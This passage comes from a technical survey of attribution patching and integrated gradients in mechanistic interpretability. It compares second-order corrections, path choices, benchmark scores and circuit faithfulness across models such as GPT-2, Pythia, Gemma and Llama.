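Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mostly from the network's response to a patch rather than the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of $M$ with the second derivative $f''(z)$ of the neuron's own activation function. The second derivative of $M$ was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Using $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$ as a correction produced an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

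The comparison is weaker evidence against local explanations than it appears. As written, the local estimate omits how strongly $M$ depends on the neuron's output. A neuron that hardly affects the answer can have a large $f''(z)$, so a low correlation is unsurprising. The table also favors a local explanation for neurons. Patching them after the activation function instead of before it lowers the error from 35% to 4%, so most of the error from patching before it seems to come from the function itself.

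The conclusion holds for attention heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The patch enters after the component's own nonlinearity, so the curvature must come from later parts of the network.

### A score for unreliable estimates

To find bad estimates without running activation patching, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$:

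$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score of 0.05 means the leading part of the error is about 5% of the estimate. With a score near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

On Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components were that far off, so flagged components still need a second test. The score was much more accurate when the analysis left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

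Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the patch came from a version with the names swapped. Activation patching measured an effect of 0.77, which ranked the head 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. The head's reliability score was 1.32. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

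### Adding the second-order term

The Hessian of a large activation would be too big to store, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass computes the gradient $g$, and a second differentiates the number $g\cdot\delta$, which yields $H\delta$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{hvp} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top(H\delta)$$

On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. It can overshoot if the curvature changes a lot between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested a multi-step version, which divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new second-order term at the start of each:

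$$\hat\Delta_{ms} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

For $a^3$ between 0 and 1, the error is 1 with one step, 0.25 with two and 0.04 with five.

The main test measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The last column shows results for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path. This test used ten points on the path and computed the average separately for each head.

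| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

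In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by 82% on the names task but by only 8% on the facts task. The method clearly works on some tasks, though 82% is the largest reduction among the larger models.

The correction also hardly changed the overall ranking of heads. It helped most near the cutoff for including a head in the circuit. On a task about comparing years, the five-step version's ranking of GPT-2's heads recovered 83% of the true top five, up from 70% without the correction. For many uses, though, the uncorrected ranking may be good enough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that attribution patching recovered circuits better than the existing automated methods, even though those used actual patching.

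### Accuracy and cost against integrated gradients

With five steps, the second-order method takes ten backward passes per head, the same as integrated gradients with ten points. In that comparison, the two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method was slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that on the difficult Pythia task it beat integrated gradients with 35 points, using less than a third as many backward passes. But the 35-point version is a weak baseline, because integrated gradients did worse with 35 points (18.5%) than with ten (17.3%).

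This result is odd because, for a smooth function, the average gradient along the path converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows. Zhang and Wang therefore treat integrated gradients as a ceiling on accuracy. The second-order method's error leveled off in the same range, whereas a steady $1/K^2$ decline would have reduced it from 47.5% to 2% after five steps. Either the function has jumps so sharp that even 35 points miss them, or part of the measured error comes from something other than the Taylor approximation, such as numerical precision.

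For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang consider integrated gradients infeasible, at about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. The advantage comes from computing the corrections for all heads in the same two backward passes and then reading off each head's part of $H\delta$. Taken literally, this gives head $i$ the correction

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$$

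The extra terms are interactions with the patches at all other heads. For example, suppose $M = ab$ and both $a$ and $b$ move from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, but the shared calculation assigns 0.5 to each. It is unclear how much these interactions matter in practice, but the good results on Llama's names task suggest they were small there.

Zhang and Wang also compared their method with two designed for other purposes. Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions between inputs, gives the second-order term half the weight that a Taylor correction needs, and it was less accurate on all nine tasks. GIM, which changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalization, was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it is meant to find connections between components, not to estimate the effects of single heads.

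### Limits of the smoothness assumption

The guarantee for these corrections assumes that the Hessian changes at a limited rate along the patch. If it changes by at most $L_3\,t\,\|\delta\|$ after a fraction $t$ of the way, then

$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

and with $K$ steps the bound is $K^2$ times smaller. For a network with smooth activation functions some finite $L_3$ normally exists, so the assumption itself asks for little. It doesn't make $L_3$ small, and a bound that is larger than the effect is useless. With ReLU or JumpReLU there may be no such constant.

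Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ by computing Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true constant it would hold for all of them, so in the exceptions the Hessian must have changed faster somewhere than the three points could show. The estimated bound therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular head.

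The evidence is also narrow. Most of the patches in the experiments came from changing a single token, and none of the tested models had more than 9 billion parameters. Applying the correction to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small reduced the error by more than 80%, but the uncorrected estimates were already almost perfectly correlated with the true effects. The paper leaves open how much curvature the autoencoder's encoder would add, which matters for gradients that pass through several autoencoders.

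### Whether the error grows with depth

The sum over layers has more curvature terms for an early patch than for a late one. But the terms differ in size and can cancel, so the number of later layers doesn't determine the error. Zhang and Wang don't state a theorem for a network's full depth, because the Jacobian factors can multiply from layer to layer.

Their measurements show no single trend across layers. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of $L_3$ fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if the error grew with the number of downstream layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout, apart from occasional spikes. $L_3$ limits only the remainder, not the second-order term, which is usually larger. The reliability score, which measures that term, peaked in layers 11 to 15 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers on the names task. These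 layers contain the circuit, so what a layer computes seems to matter more in this case than how many layers follow it.

Comparing models gives no clear pattern either. The median error for attention heads was 5.1% in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, 4.1% in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, 7.4% in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and 5.4% in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B.

There is a better reason to expect the error to grow when the whole residual stream is patched. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the plateaus around real activations in GPT-2 Large became flatter with every layer the stream passed through. The gradient on a plateau is close to zero, but replacing the stream with one from another prompt crosses the plateau's edge. In the invented layer function $3t^2 - 2t^3$ used earlier, the slope at prompt A is 0 at any depth, although moving all the way to prompt B has an effect of 1. No one seems to have tested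 this directly by inserting patches of the same relative size at every layer and plotting the error of the estimate.

### Errors that components share

When a researcher adds up the estimates for many components, errors with the same sign accumulate, as aligned errors do across layers. This seems to be common. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. A few components also cause most of the total error, and in a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of it.

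Because the errors share a sign, they can be reduced with little extra computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measure a small, varied sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only large estimates. It also gave lower errors than the second-order methods and integrated gradients at the settings they tested.

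Some errors recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a dataset doesn't remove them. On factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%, while corrections based only on curvature at the starting point reduced it by 46%. This suggests that much of the recurring error lies in the remainder, though the two methods also differ in noise and in how many heads they cover. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the learned correction made the average effects 52% less accurate, probably because the heads with exact measurements were a biased sample.

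### Freezing the nonlinearities

Attribution graphs avoid the Taylor error by freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators, which makes the connections between features linear. A linear function's second derivative is zero, so the gradient gives its changes exactly. However, this is exact only for the frozen model, and the remaining error comes from how that model differs from the original.

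An attention weight multiplied by a value shows what this changes. Suppose a patch raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3, so that the output rises from 0.2 to 1.8:

| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Frozen attention weight | 0.4 |
| Gradient | 0.8 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 1.6 |
| True change | 1.6 |

Freezing the weight gives 0.4, which is the correct effect of changing the value alone but not of the full patch. The gradient includes the change in the weight but not its interaction with the change in the value. Adding the second-order term accounts for this interaction and makes the estimate exact here, because a product of two variables has no higher-order terms. If the patch had changed only the value, all three methods would have been correct.

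Freezing each ReLU in its current on or off state does not reduce the error in a gradient estimate, because the frozen function is the tangent that the estimate already uses. In the example with two ReLUs, the model frozen at $a = 3$ computes $a - 1$, so its output falls by 2.5 when $a$ drops to 0.5, while the original model's output falls by 2. Computing the second-order correction on the frozen model does not help either, because that model's Hessian is zero.

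The error from freezing attention weights depends on the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching a whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. But when the intervention used a direction selected by training, the part of the effect that bypassed the intended route went largely through the attention weights. Nanda suggests treating normalization denominators as constants, which he considers sound if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything and badly wrong if it does.

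The choice of rule also affects which circuits researchers find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared a method based on integrated gradients with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The integrated-gradients circuits also contained more early components than the RelP circuits. The depth at which a circuit appears to begin can therefore depend on how the method handles nonlinear layers, though these comparisons don't establish which method is closer to the original model.

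## Integrated gradients and other corrections to the gradient

A gradient taken at one activation doesn't account for changes in slope between that activation and another. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the path between the two. Researchers use several versions of the method, which measure different things.

### The sum rule

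Suppose a patch moves several activations $a_i$ by amounts $\delta_i$. Integrated gradients assigns to each the amount

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}(a + t\,\delta)\,dt$$

These attributions add up to the total change in $M$. Write $g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ for the output number after a fraction $t$ of the way. By the chain rule, $g'(t) = \sum_i \delta_i\,\partial M/\partial a_i$, so

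$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = g(1) - g(0) = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

The sum rule holds for ReLU, whose kinks leave $M$ continuous, but it can fail when the gradient passes through JumpReLU dictionaries, because JumpReLU's output jumps at the threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 moves from 0.5 to 3. Its output rises from 0 to 3, but its slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrating the slope gives only 2. The integral omits the jump of 1 at the threshold because the gradient doesn't include it.

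For $M(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 1)$, the slope is 0 from $a = 0.5$ to 1 and 1 from there to 3. The mean gradient over this path of length 2.5 is therefore 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the integrated-gradients estimate is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The estimate for the reverse move is −2, and both are exact. Using only the gradient at the starting point gave 0 for the move from 0.5 to 3 and −2.5 for the reverse.

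In practice, software samples the gradient at a few points, and some of the error returns. The estimate then depends on whether each sample comes from the start, middle or end of its step:

| Number of points | Start of each step | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.19 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Every sampled slope is either 0 or 1, so an estimate from $n$ points is always a multiple of $2.5/n$. A researcher can detect this kind of error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the measured change in the model's output between the two ends of the path. But a correct sum doesn't show that the individual attributions are right.

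### Moving the input or the activations

The most common version in circuit research is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, give the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

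$$(u - u^*)^\top\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\, m\big(x^* + \tfrac{i}{T}(x - x^*)\big)}{\partial v}$$

Here $x$ and $x^*$ are the token embeddings of the original and the altered prompt, $u$ and $u^*$ are the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $m$ is the output number. The method feeds $T$ mixtures of the two prompts into the model and averages the gradient at $v$.

The alternative is to mix the activations $h$ of one layer and let only the later layers respond:

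$$(u - u^*)^\top\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,h^* + \frac{i}{T}(h - h^*)}$$

Marks and colleagues used this kind of path in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It needs a separate set of runs for every layer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, put the cost at $T$ passes for the input path and $T$ times the number of layers for the activation path. A third option moves a single component and holds all others fixed. With ten points on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, the costs are as follows:

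| What moves along the path | Passes per prompt | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 10 | A rough contribution for every edge |
| One layer's activations at a time | 320 | Shares of the effect of replacing that layer |
| One attention head at a time | 10,240 | The effect of patching that head alone |

The sum rule applies to quantities that move in a straight line. On the input path, the embeddings do this, but the activations inside the model follow curves. Suppose a component computes $u = x^2$ from the input $x$, and the rest of the model computes $m = u^2$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $m$ by 1. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $u$ is $2x^2$, which averages 2/3 along the path. Multiplying this by the change in $u$, which is 1, gives an estimate of 0.67. The estimate is too low because $u$ moves fastest near the end of the path, where the gradient is largest,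 but the formula weights every part of the path equally. If $u$ itself moves in a straight line from 0 to 1, the mean gradient is 1 and the result is exact.

Zhang and Wang describe EAP-IG as moving all components' activations at the same time. That path differs from mixing the inputs, because a nonlinear model given a mix of two inputs doesn't produce the same mix of their activations.

### A correct total with misleading parts

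When several components move together, the sum rule fixes their total but not the effect of any one of them. Let two attention heads write the same answer, with either head sufficient on its own, so that $M = \min(a + b,\,1)$. The table shows what happens to the first head when both move from 0 to 1 or back:

| | Both heads switched on | Both heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching the first head alone | 1 | 0 |
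| Gradient at the starting point | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients along the joint path | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect of patching both | 1 | −1 |

Here the plain gradient gives the exact effect of the single patch in both directions, and integrated gradients is wrong both times. The reason lies in the interactions. To second order, with $g$ for the gradient at the start and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

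$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \delta_i\,g_i + \tfrac12\sum_j \delta_i H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Patching component $i$ alone would leave only the $j = i$ term in the sum. The joint path splits each interaction equally between its two components, much as Zhang and Wang's second-order correction does when it computes all heads together.

Only the path that moves one component at a time recovers the result of activation patching. The joint path estimates a component's share in a change that affects many components. This estimate can be more useful for finding circuits.

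### Mixtures that no text produces

A common objection to integrated gradients is that the straight path it integrates along passes through activations the model never produces. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" is not the embedding of any token, so the model was never trained to handle it.

The objection matters less for a single component, because every continuous path between the same two activations gives the same total. The intermediate points only help to calculate an effect that activation patching could measure directly. With several components, the path determines how the total is divided among them. If the first of the two redundant heads moves before the second, it gets all of the attribution and the second gets none.

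Unnatural mixtures also make sampling harder. Several groups found that a model's output changes abruptly between two real activations and hardly at all near either end. Suppose the whole effect happens within 5% of the path. Five evenly spaced points are 20% apart, so one lands in this stretch only a quarter of the time. When one does, the estimate is about four times the true effect, and otherwise it is zero. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but that isn't possible when analyzing a single prompt.

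One correction, *EAP-GP* (2025), was designed to reduce saturation. It replaces the straight line with a path chosen using the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. Zhang and Wang cite it as improving the faithfulness of circuits.

Cheng and colleagues use a path with a clearer meaning. They study steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Their path runs from the unsteered to the steered state at the layer where the vector is added, so each point on it is the state that weaker steering would produce. No ordinary text produces these states, but people who steer models do use them.

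*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores components from weight gradients, without a path or an altered prompt. For each prompt, the method averages the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights over several paraphrases. Within the attention or MLP part of each layer, it then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that these gradients share across prompts. A component scores highly if the gradients in its part of the layer agree with each other and the component accounts for much of the shared directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method did about as well as EAP and its variants or better. On the names task in GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. But its scores don't estimate the effect of any intervention, and because it uses gradients only at real prompts, it can still overlook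 a component that sits in a flat region on all of them.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods still use a single point but change how they handle particular nonlinear functions. AtP\*, described in the previous section, corrects for saturated attention weights and cancelling effects, but not for errors from MLP activation functions or normalization.

GIM, by Edin, Csordás and colleagues, concerns a different property of the softmax. Attention weights always sum to 1, so when one position loses weight, the others gain it. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight on position $j$, $v_j$ the value there and $o = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ the head's output, the derivative with respect to the position's score is

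$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)$$

The term $-o$ represents the redistribution. Suppose two positions with attention scores of 4 both hold the value 1, and a third with a score of 0 holds the value 0. The output is 0.99. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.009, because most of that position's attention weight moves to the other high-scoring position. Lowering both reduces it by 0.32, but the gradient estimates for the two positions add up to only 0.036. According to Zhang and Wang, GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that causes this underestimate. Both positions then receive larger attribution scores, which makes them easier to find but overstates the effect of either one alone.

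*RelP* takes its rules from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. For an activation function $f$ with input $z$, the usual rule replaces the slope $f'(z)$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. Multiplying this ratio by $z$ gives $f(z)$, so if $f(0) = 0$, the rule gives the exact change in the function's output when its input is set to zero.

For other patches, the ratio is also an approximation. GELU has a slope of −0.08 at an input of −1, but its output rises by 2.11 when the input moves from −1 to 2. The gradient predicts a change of −0.25, while the ratio predicts 0.48, which has the right sign but is far too small. With ReLU, the ratio equals the slope everywhere except at zero, so this rule can't correct the error caused by the kink in the two-ReLU example.

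| Method | What it repairs | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | Softmax saturation at patched queries and keys, cancellation between paths | MLP activation functions, normalization |
| GIM | Redistribution of attention, normalization | MLP activation functions |
| RelP | Misleading local slopes | Most of the curvature in large patches |
| Integrated gradients | Curvature along the chosen path | Jumps, the division of joint effects |

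Measurements for AtP\* and GIM fit this division. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the relative error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP\* and 2.6% with GIM. For neurons patched before their activation function, it only fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP\* and 31.4% with GIM. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of how it handles cancellation differs from that of Kramár and colleagues, so their AtP\* results may not be representative.

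The good result for GIM also contrasts with the same paper's main test, in which GIM was usually worse than the plain gradient and recovered fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the plain gradient recovered 46% of the true top five heads, compared with 24% for GIM. The two tests used different prompts, and the main test counted only the five heads with the largest effects. GIM may improve the estimate for a typical head while ranking the most important heads less accurately.

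### Scores on a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the distance score is

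$$\int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

A score of zero is best, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. In the table, EAP is the plain gradient estimate for edges. Both versions of integrated gradients used five points.

| Task | Model | Exact patching of each edge | EAP | EAP-IG, input path | EAP-IG, activation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
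| Names | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | Not run | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | Not run | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | Not run | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colors | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Colors | Gemma-2-2B | Not run | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Colors | Llama-3.1-8B | Not run | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2-2B | Not run | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
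| Science, easy | Llama-3.1-8B | Not run | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1-8B | Not run | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input path performs best on average, both on this score and on a second one that rewards components for improving the model's performance. Its lead on the distance score is small. Averaged over the eleven results, the input path scores 0.068, EAP 0.075 and the activation path 0.095. Without the names task in Qwen, EAP would be slightly ahead of the input path. In Llama, the deepest of the four models, integrated gradients brought no clear gain on any task and did worse on two. This is surprising, because more layers should mean more curvature for it to correct. Five points may be too few for a model of that depth.

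Circuits small enough to read also have little effect on the score. The integral weights all values of $k$ equally, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges determine 90% of the score, and those with less than 1% determine only 1%. Other choices affected the score more than the path did. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it used activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. The difference arose partly because the evaluation also used altered prompts. Selecting whole components instead of edges raised the score to 0.38, because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

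The input path is rarely too slow to use. Zhang and Wang measured 1.6 seconds for EAP on GPT-2 small and 4.9 seconds for the input path, while testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes took at least 12 minutes with any method. They also report that their second-order correction improves the benchmark's scores.

### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

In the table's Qwen results, exact patching produced much worse circuits than the estimates did, even though it measures the true effect of every edge. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. They evaluated each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. The activation path reached 0.81, EAP 0.73, the input path 0.71 and exact patching 0.28, which is below the 0.44 for random scores.

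One likely cause is that Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. The other likely cause is that exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact, whereas a circuit test removes thousands at once. Switching off either of the two redundant heads alone has no effect, so a ranking by exact effects puts both at the bottom, but a circuit that leaves out both no longer produces the answer. Integrated gradients gives each head −0.5, which is wrong as an estimate of the effect of patching one head but keeps both in the circuit.

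Interactions can't be the whole explanation, because a method that learns which edges to remove together wasn't the best either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that accurate effects don't imply a faithful circuit. To find out what one head does, it is better to use the path that changes only that head, or to patch the head directly. The better test of a circuit is to remove everything outside it and measure the result.

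### Circuits that recur and circuits that explain errors

We may still learn little about a task from a faithful circuit. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of components each time. The circuits were fairly stable within a task. Components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 88.6% of each circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP.

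The circuits were also much the same for every task. With EAP-IG, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With RelP the difference was 5.4 points. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but less stable, since the recurring neurons covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

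A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score without reproducing the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Their EAP-IG circuit for the names task kept 6,498 edges of GPT-2 small, about a fifth of the total, and had a faithfulness of 0.99 when they replaced the rest of the model with average activations. It made the same choice as the model on 99% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 42% of those it got wrong. Guessing between the two names would have matched half of the errors. Errors are too rare to affect the average score much. One of their test sets contained 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model on up to 99% of prompts.

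Part of the gap arises because a model's wrong answers often win by a small margin. On the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges reproduced 80% of the model's correct answers and 55% of its errors. Among correct answers that had won by a similarly small margin, it reproduced only 47%. On the names task, however, the gap remained after the same adjustment for margin.

In that task, the circuit failed to reproduce many of the model's errors at least partly because it lacked some components. Zhang, Geng and colleagues started from the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, used gradients to shortlist attention heads at particular token positions, and tested the candidates with exact interventions. Adding 63 of these candidates raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts and reduced agreement on correct answers by less than half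 a percentage point.
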